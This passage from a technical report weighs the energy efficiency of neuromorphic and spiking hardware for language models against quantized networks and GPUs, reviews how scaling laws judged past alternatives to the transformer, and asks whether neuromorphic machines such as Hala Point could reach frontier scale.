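| 32-bit | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Quantized | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking version uses 2.5 times less energy than the 32-bit version but slightly more than the quantized one. Its arithmetic is the most efficient of the three, but the energy it uses for memory outweighs that saving over the quantized version.

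This comparison may overestimate the energy neuromorphic chips use, because they keep potentials in small memories beside the neurons rather than in a large cache. It also leaves out the energy of fetching weights, which could change the result in either direction. *Sustainable AI* (2025), a survey of the mathematics of spiking networks, points out that ordinary accelerators fetch a value once and reuse it in many consecutive multiplications, and argues that spiking networks should be compared with optimized systems of that kind.

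Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) made a more careful comparison in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, pairing each spiking network with a quantized network that can represent the same values. A neuron that can fire up to T times has T + 1 possible outputs, which an ordinary network can store in log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. With three time steps, a neuron can fire zero to three times, so 2 bits are enough.

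Yan and colleagues' energy model includes arithmetic, weight fetches, local reads and writes of the membrane potential, and messages between the chip's cores. A spike sent on its own takes more energy than a bit in a steady stream of data, because it needs an address and must be routed through the chip's network. For a typical neuromorphic chip, they assume 3 picojoules to send a spike to the next core, a figure based on Intel's first Loihi chip, and 0.25 picojoules per bit for streamed data.

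Under these assumptions, a spiking network with five time steps has to keep its firing rate below 5.7% to use less energy than a quantized network in which 80% of activations are zero. The limit is about 8% with three steps and 30% with one. A spiking network with two steps and a firing rate of 2% has a real energy advantage on such a chip, but the networks people train often fire more than that. When Yan and colleagues put measured firing rates from VGG16, an image network, into their model, the spiking and quantized versions used almost the same energy on CIFAR-10 with three time steps, but both classified only about 82% of images correctly. With seven steps, accuracy rose to 93%, and the spiking version used 2.2 times as much energy as the quantized one.

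The October language models have the advantage of a single time step, but their firing rate of 36% is high. In this energy model, once more than about 12 to 17% of neurons fire, sending every value, including the zeros, takes less energy than sending the spikes one by one. A chip running one of these models could still skip additions for silent inputs, but it would use less energy without event-driven communication, which is one of the main reasons to build a neuromorphic chip.

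Saving energy with neuromorphic systems is particularly hard in large data centers, because they process many requests together and a GPU can fetch each weight once for all of them. Yan and colleagues studied a spiking network with four time steps and a 10% firing rate. When each input needed its own weight fetches, the spiking network saved energy as long as spikes traveled less than about 0.46 hops between cores on average. With 64 inputs sharing each fetch, the limit fell to 0.05, so nearly all spikes would have to stay within their own core. Earlier studies of networks mapped onto neuromorphic hardware found averages of 0.64 and 1.5 hops.

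These are all calculations, and a clever design could do better than they predict. But they show that the usual savings of six or twelve times come partly from comparing spikes with inefficient arithmetic and ignoring the energy that memory uses.

### Measurements on real machines

On an ordinary GPU, spikes can increase energy use. Liu measured SymbolicLight V1, whose perplexity was 7.7% above that of a GPT-2 model of nearly the same size, on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti:

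| Model | Tokens per second | Power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymbolicLight, 194 million | 22.8 | 65 W | 2,848 mJ |
| GPT-2, 201 million | 91.5 | 83 W | 905 mJ |

On a GPU, the spiking model drew less power but took four times as long, so it used about three times as much energy per token. It was also slightly worse at predicting text. The GPU energy figures are rough because Liu read the power once after each run and multiplied it by the average time. On a desktop processor the gap was much smaller, with the spiking model using 4,559 millijoules against 3,752.

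This result is due more to the software and the GPU than to spiking itself. About 90% of the values SymbolicLight's encoder outputs are zero, but the GPU still multiplies by them, and it has to update the spiking neurons one token at a time.

A neuromorphic chip would avoid some of that waste, though probably not most of it. Only two of the major matrix operations in each block take spikes as input, and they hold roughly a quarter of the model's weights by the published parameter counts, so the rest of the network would run much as before. Liu gives no estimate for neuromorphic hardware, arguing that zeros alone don't prove that a chip would skip any work.

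Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a 370-million-parameter model on a neuromorphic chip. The model's neurons send 16-bit numbers, so it isn't a spiking network in the usual sense. It suits the chip because each weight in its large matrices is either zero or plus or minus a single constant, which lets the hardware add and subtract instead of multiplying, and because a recurrent state that stays beside the neurons replaces attention.

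They compared it with two transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU for devices such as robots, and with a transformer of the same size on an H100, a data-center GPU. All the models generated one text at a time. The ranges cover input lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 mJ |
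| Llama-style, 400 million, Jetson | 13–15 | 719–1,200 mJ |
| Qwen, 500 million, Jetson | 13–15 | 785–1,200 mJ |
| Transformer, 370 million, H100 | 21–23 | 5,500–8,200 mJ |

Loihi 2 was about three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half as much energy, or a third as much with the longest texts. The H100 does badly here because a single small model leaves most of it idle.

Loihi 2's advantage is smaller when the model reads a prompt, because a GPU can then process many tokens at once. Loihi 2 used 3.7 millijoules per token, and the best result on the Jetson was 4.4. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, an H100 running the same model as Loihi used 0.9 millijoules per token.

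The comparison doesn't hold quality constant. The model on Loihi averaged 39.6% on six language tests, where guessing would give about 33%, while Qwen averaged 51.1%. Most of that difference probably comes from Qwen's training, which doesn't affect the energy per token. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, averaged 41.1%, so the fair quality gap is about 1.5 percentage points. But Abreu and colleagues didn't run that transformer on the Jetson. The Llama-style model they ran there was trained for Italian, and they didn't report its scores.

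The Jetson models also used 16-bit weights and activations. Quantizing them could have saved a good deal of energy, and halving their energy use would have eliminated most of Loihi's lead. The Loihi system left out the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities. The layer that produces the probabilities would have needed seven chips beyond the 24 the model already occupied.

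Abreu and colleagues initially estimated, from measurements on one chip, that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per token. When they ran it on 24 chips, they measured 405 millijoules, nearly seven times as much. The estimate had left out communication between chips, among other things. Further optimization may close much of the gap, as they expect, but the usual energy estimates for spiking networks have been tested even less against hardware.

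The model they used might also have a low compute multiplier. *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024), which introduced it, compared it with transformers at three sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters. The transformers scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher on average, but the new model's loss fell faster with compute, and in a projection the two loss curves crossed at about 10²³ FLOPs. Beyond that point the multiplier would be below 1, so extra compute would no longer offset any energy saving. But the crossing point is at about 60 times the compute of the largest model trained, and three sizes are too few to support a projection that far.

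### Which workloads should favor neuromorphic machines?

*A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms* (Aimone, 2025; revised March 2026) treats a program as a graph of neurons and connections built into the hardware. The space the program needs grows with the size of the graph, and the time it takes depends on the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order. In both respects, an ideal neuromorphic machine is no better than an ideal conventional machine with unlimited processors.

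Energy is different. A conventional machine uses energy for every operation and memory access in its schedule. An ideal neuromorphic machine uses it only when something happens:

energy ∝ Σ_t (neurons updated at step t + spikes sent over connections at step t)

If a fixed share of the connections is active at every step, this sum grows as fast as the conventional machine's energy. The neuromorphic machine gains a scaling advantage only if larger computations use a smaller share of the graph's possible activity.

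Aimone's main example of a task that suits neuromorphic machines is a simulation on a mesh, in which each point exchanges information with a few neighbors until the system settles. A million points with four neighbors each would send 40 billion messages over 10,000 steps if every point stayed active throughout. If activity instead halved every 100 steps, they would send about 0.58 billion, 69 times fewer, and running the simulation for longer would add almost no more messages. Aimone also expects neuromorphic machines to suit graph searches, where activity moves along a narrow front, as well as optimization problems, random sampling and some recurrent networks.

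Aimone gives dense neural-network layers as a negative example. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million connections. If 36% of the inputs fire, 360,000 of those connections carry a spike. Doubling the layer's width quadruples both numbers, so the saving stays at 2.8 times however large the layer gets. Aimone doesn't discuss transformers separately, but dense layers account for most of a transformer's arithmetic. The October data are consistent with this, since the firing rate depended on tokens per parameter, not model size.

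Neuromorphic hardware would still save energy if it always used a twentieth as much per operation and the multiplier stayed at 14. But forecasters shouldn't expect sparse spikes to save a larger share of the energy as models grow, unless researchers find networks that fire less as they get bigger. Conventional machines can also exploit sparse activity, as they do with mixture-of-experts models, although scheduling it takes extra work.

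The framework may understate the neuromorphic advantage because it assumes that a conventional processor uses the same energy to reach any part of its memory, whatever the memory's size. In real machines, data has farther to travel in a larger memory, as Katti and colleagues stress. But data also has to travel across real neuromorphic chips, as the Loihi test showed. Aimone notes that linear algebra seems well suited to crossbars, so the pessimism about dense layers applies mainly to spiking chips.

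### Bill Dally's objections

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has argued that spiking systems struggle to show clear, repeatable gains on the workloads and benchmarks that matter in commercial AI. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* reports his argument from a webinar, along with three more technical objections that it attributes only to "critics".

Spikes are a poor way to represent numbers in dense models. A whole number from 0 to 15 fits into 4 bits, but a neuron may have to send up to 15 spikes to express it, each with its own address. The comparison by Yan and colleagues supports this, since the spiking network nearly always did worse with longer time windows. A designer can avoid the problem by allowing one spike per token, as in SpikeGPT, but this sacrifices precision.

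Another objection is that analog computing loses its advantage once the energy used for conversion, storage and communication is included. Large arrays spread this overhead over many operations, because a column with 1,000 devices adds up 1,000 products and needs only one conversion at the end. This helps less when the converters have to be precise, as they did in the analog training study.

The third is that conventional chips keep improving, largely by using numbers with fewer bits, which lowers e_T in the break-even condition. If the next generation of GPUs halves the energy per operation, a spiking system with a multiplier of 14 has to be 28 times as efficient as today's GPUs to break even.

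TechTarget cites a study in which Loihi 2 used 100 times less energy than a conventional processor and 30 times less than a GPU to combine data from several sensors. In 2025 research on simple image classification, a neuromorphic chip used 99.5% less energy than an Nvidia GTX 1080, although that card dates from 2016. These results are good evidence that neuromorphic chips can save energy on small tasks with sparse input. But Dally's point is about the large, dense models that most of the industry runs, which these results don't cover.

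Dally works for the company with the most to lose if neuromorphic chips succeed, so readers may reasonably want other evidence. But *STEP*, whose developers want spiking transformers to succeed, also found no energy advantage over a quantized transformer. The Loihi 2 language model is the best counterexample so far, but its twofold advantage is over an unquantized model on a small GPU, which probably would not persuade Dally.

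## How have scaling laws predicted the fate of other alternatives to the transformer?

Scaling laws have been fairly good at predicting how well an alternative to the transformer will perform at a larger size, but worse at predicting whether people will use it. Most alternatives that researchers have carefully measured improve with compute about as fast as transformers do. Few have replaced the transformer outright, but several are now used for some of the layers in large models. The lack of a scaling law does not disqualify an architecture, since the transformer took over language modeling before it had a scaling law.

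### Slope and offset

An alternative can be worse than a transformer in two ways. If its reducible loss falls with the same exponent, it has an offset, which means that it always needs the same multiple of the transformer's compute. If its exponent is smaller, it has a worse slope, and the multiple grows. When the transformer's reducible loss falls as C^−γ and the alternative's as C^−γ′, the compute multiplier m changes as

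m ∝ C^(γ/γ′ − 1)

where C is the transformer's compute. With exponents of 0.10 and 0.08, for example, m grows 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and 32-fold over a millionfold increase. More efficient hardware could make up for an offset, but a worse slope eventually cancels any fixed saving.

### LSTMs

Before transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text. With equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context just as well but fell behind on later ones. A transformer can access any earlier token directly, while an LSTM can use only what remains in its memory.

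That comparison used parameters rather than compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared compute and found that LSTMs and transformers have different scaling slopes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. Removing four refinements made to the transformer since 2017 barely changed its slope, so those refinements only reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

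The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. Their estimate of a roughly 350-fold gap at 2023 training budgets extrapolates very far from these measurements. The measurements also came too late to predict the outcome, since transformers had already displaced LSTMs by 2020.

### Ten architectures in 2022

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, at a time when the outcome was less clear. They trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and fitted a line to each architecture's results. Each slope below is roughly the drop in loss, in nats, when the compute of one forward pass increases tenfold.

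| Architecture | Main change | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 0.54 |
| GLU-Transformer | gates in the feed-forward layers | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | design found by automated search | 0.44 |
| Performer | approximate attention that is faster on long texts | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | mixture of experts | 0.23 |

The plain transformer had the best scaling slope, although it often wasn't the best model at a given size. The Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss than the plain transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). Performer started 0.41 nats behind the plain transformer and was 0.55 behind at 739 million parameters. Tay and colleagues advised caution about spending a lot of compute on any design that drastically changes attention.

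This was sensible advice for Performer. But a forecaster who ranked the architectures by slope would have dismissed two that succeeded. Gated feed-forward layers are now standard, including in Llama and Mistral, and mixtures of experts are common in frontier models.

The slope for the gated version was misleading. This version was ahead of the plain transformer at the four smaller sizes and level with it at the largest, so its line was flatter even though it did no worse at any size. A single bad run distorted the Switch Transformer's slope. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled up the largest Switch model poorly, and its loss was higher than that of the next size down. A line through the other four sizes in their results has a slope of about 0.50, close to the transformer's.

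### Models that avoid full attention

Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear-complexity models instead keep a fixed-size running summary, so their computation grows in proportion to the length. They include linear attention, newer recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba.

Performer's poor result did not hold for all linear models. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared three newer designs with a Llama-style transformer, using models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. In its fits, ten times more compute cuts the loss by 16.8% for the transformer and by 15.9% to 16.2% for the linear models. The linear models had slightly lower losses in the range tested. Even if the difference in slope is real,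 the multiplier would grow by no more than 15% with each tenfold increase in compute. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for vision models.

The loss curves didn't show an important weakness, though. When Shen and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked the models to retrieve it, the transformer succeeded about half the time. The best linear model succeeded about 30% of the time, and only in shorter texts. A linear model's fixed-size summary of the text can be good enough to predict most tokens and still lose the detail a user asks about.

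The largest study of this kind, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), found that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that computers can train in parallel, had lower loss than transformers at every training budget tested, from 2.8×10¹⁸ to 8.5×10²² FLOPs. The study trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM's scaling exponent also stayed constant when models were trained on as many as 2,200 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio of about 20.

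Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and the study covers loss and speed but not retrieval. Part of xLSTM's lead comes from the use of 8,192-token contexts, where attention takes up much of the transformer's compute, so the lead would probably be smaller with short texts. The study is still much stronger evidence than exists for any neuromorphic system. It also shows that a poor scaling result for one design can be a poor guide to its successors, since redesigning the LSTM seems to have closed a gap that scaling up the old version would have widened.

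### Hybrids

Developers have mostly dealt with the retrieval problem by keeping some attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a design with one attention layer for every three recurrent layers. They trained this hybrid, a pure transformer and a purely recurrent model on the same data at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each architecture.

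The hybrid's and the transformer's exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When Merrill and colleagues fixed them at a shared value of 0.22, the data constant B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The data penalty for D tokens is B/D^0.22, so the transformer needs about (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to get the same penalty.

They then checked the fit at a much larger scale, where it predicted a loss of 2.142 for a 7-billion-parameter hybrid trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The actual loss was 2.136. Compared with a similar transformer, the hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. Scaling laws succeeded here as a way to judge a new architecture. Their projection that the savings keep growing up to 70 billion parameters is less certain. At 10²² FLOPs, the predicted lead is only 0.04 nats, and the error bars include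 zero.

Tests of small models can mislead. In the fits, the purely recurrent model had the lowest loss of the three at small sizes, but the hybrid had a lower loss than it at medium and large sizes.

Not every hybrid beats a transformer. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that the loss curves of several hybrids almost coincided with that of full attention. The models differed much more in how well they used long contexts, but those differences shrank with further training. A hybrid that only matches the transformer's loss can be worth using because it needs less memory for long texts. Merrill and colleagues list several large hybrids, including Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5.

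### Low precision and the MatMul-free projection

BitNet quantizes the weights in a transformer's dense layers to just −1, 0 and +1. According to *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, it stays competitive with Llama-like models at up to 3 billion parameters. The usual scaling formula has no term for the number of bits, but Beck and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues on "precision-aware" laws, which treat precision as a variable alongside parameters and data. Such laws could also be useful for neuromorphic systems by showing how many extra parameters or tokens a model needs to make up for lower precision.

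The MatMul-free model, a version of which later ran on Loihi 2, uses the same three weight values but also gets rid of attention, which still multiplies matrices in BitNet. When the researchers tried restricting those matrices in the same way, training failed to converge, so they used a simple recurrent memory instead:

h_t = f_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + (1 − f_t) ⊙ c_t

Here h is the memory, c is new information from the current token, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each entry of f lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old memory to keep.

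They trained this model and a Llama-style transformer at three sizes. The compute figures below come from the 6ND rule, and the last column shows the transformer's lead in average accuracy on six language tests.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 15 billion | 3.3×10¹⁹ | 0.8 points |
| 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 7.8×10²⁰ | 1.8 points |
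| 2.7 billion | 100 billion | 1.6×10²¹ | 0.8 points |

The MatMul-free model's loss is projected to fall below the transformer's at about 10²³ FLOPs. That requires its loss to fall faster with compute than the transformer's, which would be unusual.

The evidence for the predicted crossing is weak. The accuracy gap grew before it shrank, so the tests don't show the claimed steady narrowing. The middle model trained on 77 tokens per parameter and the other two on about 40, which mixes the effect of size with the effect of data. The crossing point is also very sensitive to small errors. If the gap at 1.6×10²¹ FLOPs is 0.04 nats and closes by 0.02 nats with each tenfold increase in compute, the curves cross at 1.6×10²³ FLOPs. If it closes by 0.01 nats instead, they cross at 1.6×10²⁵ FLOPs.

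The paper compares the crossing point to the training compute of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B. By the 6ND rule, those models used about 7×10²³ and 8×10²³ FLOPs, so the crossing is seven or eight times closer than the comparison implies.

As of early December 2026, there doesn't seem to be a published test of the projection. *Towards Resilient and Efficient LLMs* (2024) compares the MatMul-free model with two others, but only on efficiency and resistance to adversarial inputs. A direct test at 20 tokens per parameter would need a model of about 29 billion parameters trained on nearly 600 billion tokens. That would be expensive but feasible, since Beck and colleagues used about three times as much compute for their whole xLSTM study. For now, the projection is a reason to run a larger experiment, but forecasters shouldn't count it as evidence that the MatMul-free model will beat the transformer.

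### What the cases have in common

| Alternative | Largest model trained | Compared with a transformer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 20.5 million | worse slope | transformers replaced it |
| Performer | 739 million | worse slope | newer linear designs scale better |
| Gated feed-forward layers | 2.9 billion | similar slope, small lead | now standard |
| Newer linear models | 7 billion | similar slope, worse retrieval | similar layers appear in hybrids |
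| xLSTM | 7 billion | lower loss at every budget | too early to tell |
| Recurrent hybrid | 7 billion | similar slope, lead in data use | several large models use the approach |
| MatMul-free model | 2.7 billion | behind, with a steeper projected curve | no published test |

Offsets are more common than differences in slope, at least among designs that train well. *Differential Transformer* (2024) reports another example, a design that modifies attention. According to its fitted curves, the design matches an 11-billion-parameter transformer with 62% of the parameters and a 13-billion-parameter one with 60%, so its advantage is nearly constant. The two clear differences in slope, for LSTMs and Performer, favored the standard transformer.

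Small-scale rankings did reverse, but between designs that started close together, such as the Evolved Transformer and the plain transformer. None of these studies recorded an alternative that overcame a 14-fold compute disadvantage, like that of the October spiking models, through scale alone. Better designs are a more plausible way to close a gap that large. The part of the spiking models' disadvantage that comes from the RWKV backbone looks especially fixable, since other recurrent models now match transformers.

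The alternatives that did best kept much of the transformer's design. Spiking layers might likewise be used in mixed models, as they already are in SymbolicLight, before a fully spiking model becomes competitive.

This record probably makes alternatives look better than they are. Researchers seldom run large scaling studies of designs that failed in small tests, and the people who run scaling studies often developed the design themselves. All of these models also ran on ordinary GPUs, so the record provides no evidence about the risks of new hardware.

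### The transformer before its scaling law

Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and it soon overtook recurrent networks in machine translation. By 2018, leading language models were based on it. When Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law in January 2020, they could already cite several transformers from the previous two years that approached human performance on many language tasks. The law helped justify much larger models, but it did not contribute to the transformer's initial success.

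Informal evidence of scaling appeared in the meantime. In 2019, according to Tay and colleagues, the developers of the T5 transformers found that performance on language tasks rose steadily as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had also found predictable scaling in deep learning more generally, with exponents that changed little between architectures.

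The transformer's advantage over older models was also large enough to notice without fitting a curve. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 levels of compute, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a modern transformer. Other estimates they cite range from 20 to 60 times. Transformers were easy to try, too, because they ran well on the GPUs researchers already had.

The closest neuromorphic equivalent to T5 is probably the family of spiking image models that became more accurate as they grew to 173 million parameters. The trend is respectable, but it covers a much smaller range than T5's, and the models didn't clearly beat conventional networks. Spiking language models have had almost the opposite history to the transformer's. They now have a scaling law, but it shows them performing much worse than conventional models at equal compute.

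Neuromorphic chips save energy on small sensor tasks, which could lead to broader uses, as translation did for the transformer. But researchers could take the transformer from translation to general language modeling on the same hardware, while a chip that does well on sparse sensor data may lose most of its advantage when running a large, dense language model.

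## Could neuromorphic hardware reach frontier scale?

Neuromorphic hardware is far from frontier scale and probably won't get there in the next few years. The largest machines are research prototypes, and the best-documented one could hold a language model of roughly 6 to 18 billion parameters. The largest spiking model in the October study used about a five-millionth of the training compute of Grok 4, one of the largest conventional models. Factories could make many more digital neuromorphic chips, so the main obstacles for those are money, software and the steady improvement of GPUs. Analog chips also have manufacturing problems.

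### The largest machines

In 2024, Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses (connections between neurons) and draws at most 2,600 watts. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, planned to use it for problems in device physics, computer architecture and computer science. According to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024), Intel did not plan to sell it.

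SpiNNaker2, the successor to the Manchester machine, came out of the Human Brain Project, a large European research program. Its main purpose is to simulate brains. Kudithipudi and colleagues list a system with 5.2 billion neurons, announced by the company SpiNNcloud. Sandia has an installation with roughly 175 million neurons.

In August 2025, China's Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic computer with 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses that uses about 2,000 watts. The university said it had simulated animal brains on the machine and run a brain-inspired version of a DeepSeek language model. Running a language model is closer to mainstream AI than most uses of neuromorphic computers, but this was a demonstration, not a service with many users.

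All three machines are digital, and analog systems are much smaller. In Kudithipudi and colleagues' timeline, BrainScaleS-1, a German system, had 3.9 million analog neurons, and NeuRRAM, a chip that computes in resistive memory, had 12,300 neurons.

### How large a language model could Hala Point hold?

Neuron counts are a poor guide to the size of model a machine can run, because most parameters are weights on the connections between neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has a million parameters if each neuron receives 1,000 inputs, and ten million if each receives 10,000. The neuron count also depends on how detailed the neurons are. SpiNNaker2 simulates neurons in software, so it can run many simple ones or fewer complicated ones.

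Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity with that of an owl's brain. But at full capacity, Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while biological neurons often have thousands.

Synapses are closer to parameters than neurons are, but Hala Point's 128 billion synapses don't guarantee that it can hold a model with 128 billion parameters. Intel specifies 192 kilobytes of memory for each Loihi 2 core, so Hala Point's 140,544 cores have about 27 gigabytes in total, or less than 2 bits per synapse. Language models can work with weights that small, but the machine also has to store the neurons' states and the addresses they send spikes to.

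Two real networks give a better idea of the hardware's capacity than advertised neuron counts do. To measure Hala Point's speed, Intel used a test network with 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons. Fully connected, it would have had 62 billion weights, but Intel removed nine-tenths of them, leaving about 6.2 billion at 8 bits each. The network used only 30 million neurons, less than 3% of the number advertised for Hala Point. Abreu and colleagues ran a 370-million-parameter language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips, with another seven needed for its output layer.

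| Basis for the estimate | Assumption | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse count | one synapse per parameter | 128 billion |
| Total memory | nothing stored except 8-bit weights | 27 billion |
| Loihi 2 language model | the same number of chips per parameter | 14–18 billion |
| Intel's test network | the test filled the machine | 6 billion |

The last two rows are the most realistic. About 6 billion parameters seems right for a model with 8-bit weights, and 14 to 18 billion for one whose weights take only three values. A dense model might fit somewhat better than Intel's pruned test network, which may have to store the position of each remaining weight.

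Frontier models are hundreds of times larger. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the biggest models of 2026 have around 10 trillion parameters, although their developers haven't confirmed this. Storing that many would take about 600 to 1,600 Hala Points. Together they would draw at most 1.5 to 4 megawatts, which is modest for a data center, but they would contain 650,000 to 1.9 million chips.

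Neuromorphic systems would need so many chips because they store weights on the same chip as the computing circuits, where memory takes up a lot of silicon. A GPU keeps most weights in separate memory chips, which store far more data in the same area. The difference matters especially for mixture-of-experts models, because most of a neuromorphic machine's silicon would be storing experts that the current token didn't need.

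### The distance to frontier training

| Training run | Compute (FLOPs) | Compared with the largest spiking run |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in the October spiking study | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6×10²³ | 6,000 times |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | up to 10²⁶ | up to 1 million times |
| Grok 4 | about 5×10²⁶ | 5 million times |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 10 million times |

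Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) attributes the GPT-6 Astra figure to the New York Times. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) attributes the Claude figure to Anthropic and says it includes reinforcement learning. Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. HeTheir earlier estimate for the largest runs of 2026 was 1.3×10²⁷ FLOPs, but Nesov now guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 may have needed about 3×10²⁶. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, which is small next to a gap of a millionfold or more.

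The spiking study is so small mainly because nobody funded a larger one. A single H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed could perform 10²⁰ FLOPs in about three days. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run a thousand times larger would cost about $140,000, which a well-funded research group could afford, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost about $140 million. If spiking models still needed 14 times as much compute as transformers, matching a transformer trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs would take 1.4×10²⁷ FLOPs, more than any run in the table.

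All of that would run on GPUs, and building the same capacity from neuromorphic chips is a separate problem. Intel says Hala Point can perform up to 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second on conventional neural networks, about as many as ten H100s. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest AI data centers, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Matching it would take 70,000 Hala Points, or 81 million Loihi 2 chips. These chips are small, but together they would have roughly four times the silicon area of the H100s.

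The power comparison looks much better for neuromorphic hardware. The Hala Points would draw at most about 180 megawatts, compared with 1.1 gigawatts for the data center. But Intel reached its figure for operations per second on a network with nine-tenths of its weights removed and only a tenth of its neurons active at each step. Intel also reports a rate of 380 trillion synapses per second. If each of those counts as a multiplication and an addition, Hala Point performs 0.76 quadrillion operations per second, so Intel's higher figure probably includes about 25 skipped operations for each one performed. A dense language model would have far fewer operations that could be skipped.

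Intel's figures are also for running a network that has already been trained. Loihi 2 can change its weights using local learning rules, but large-scale training still relies on backpropagation, which runs on GPUs. So if neuromorphic machines reach frontier scale at all, they will probably do so first by running models trained on GPUs, which would be enough to make them commercially important.

### A moving target

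A new chip has to compete with the GPUs on sale when it ships, which will have improved since its design began. Estimates of annual gains in AI chips' energy efficiency range from about 30% to 40%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 40%, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the annual gain for whole supercomputers at 34%.

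This adds a term to the break-even condition for energy. If GPUs improve by a factor of g each year and the chip ships in t years, a system with a compute multiplier of m needs an advantage per operation over today's GPUs greater than

m × g^t

The results below assume an improvement of 40% a year, so g = 1.4.

| System | Ships now | In 3 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog training (m = 1.7) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
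| Spiking, all silent neurons skipped (m = 5) | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Spiking, nothing skipped (m = 14) | 14 | 38 | 75 |

The target may improve more slowly in the future. Some past gains came from using fewer bits per number, and Epoch AI writes that most of the easy improvements of this kind are gone, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Neuromorphic chips also benefit from better transistors, but only if someone pays to redesign them for each new manufacturing process.

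GPUs are improving especially fast at inference, the task for which neuromorphic chips are most likely to replace them first. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of computing capacity therefore grew about 1.8-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, the areas where neuromorphic designers hope to outperform GPUs.

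Neuromorphic hardware would find it even harder to compete on price than on energy. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Electricity is also a small part of what a frontier system costs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would cost about $630 million, less than a tenth as much as the hardware. Even a chip that used no electricity would not save its owner money if it cost 10% more for the same work.

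Energy efficiency matters more to a company that can't get a larger grid connection, because efficient chips let it do more work at the same site. Even then, GPUs account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the GPUs used a tenth as much power and everything else stayed the same, total power use would fall by about 36%. In practice the saving would be larger, since chips that use less power need less cooling.

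### The hardware lottery and the software gap

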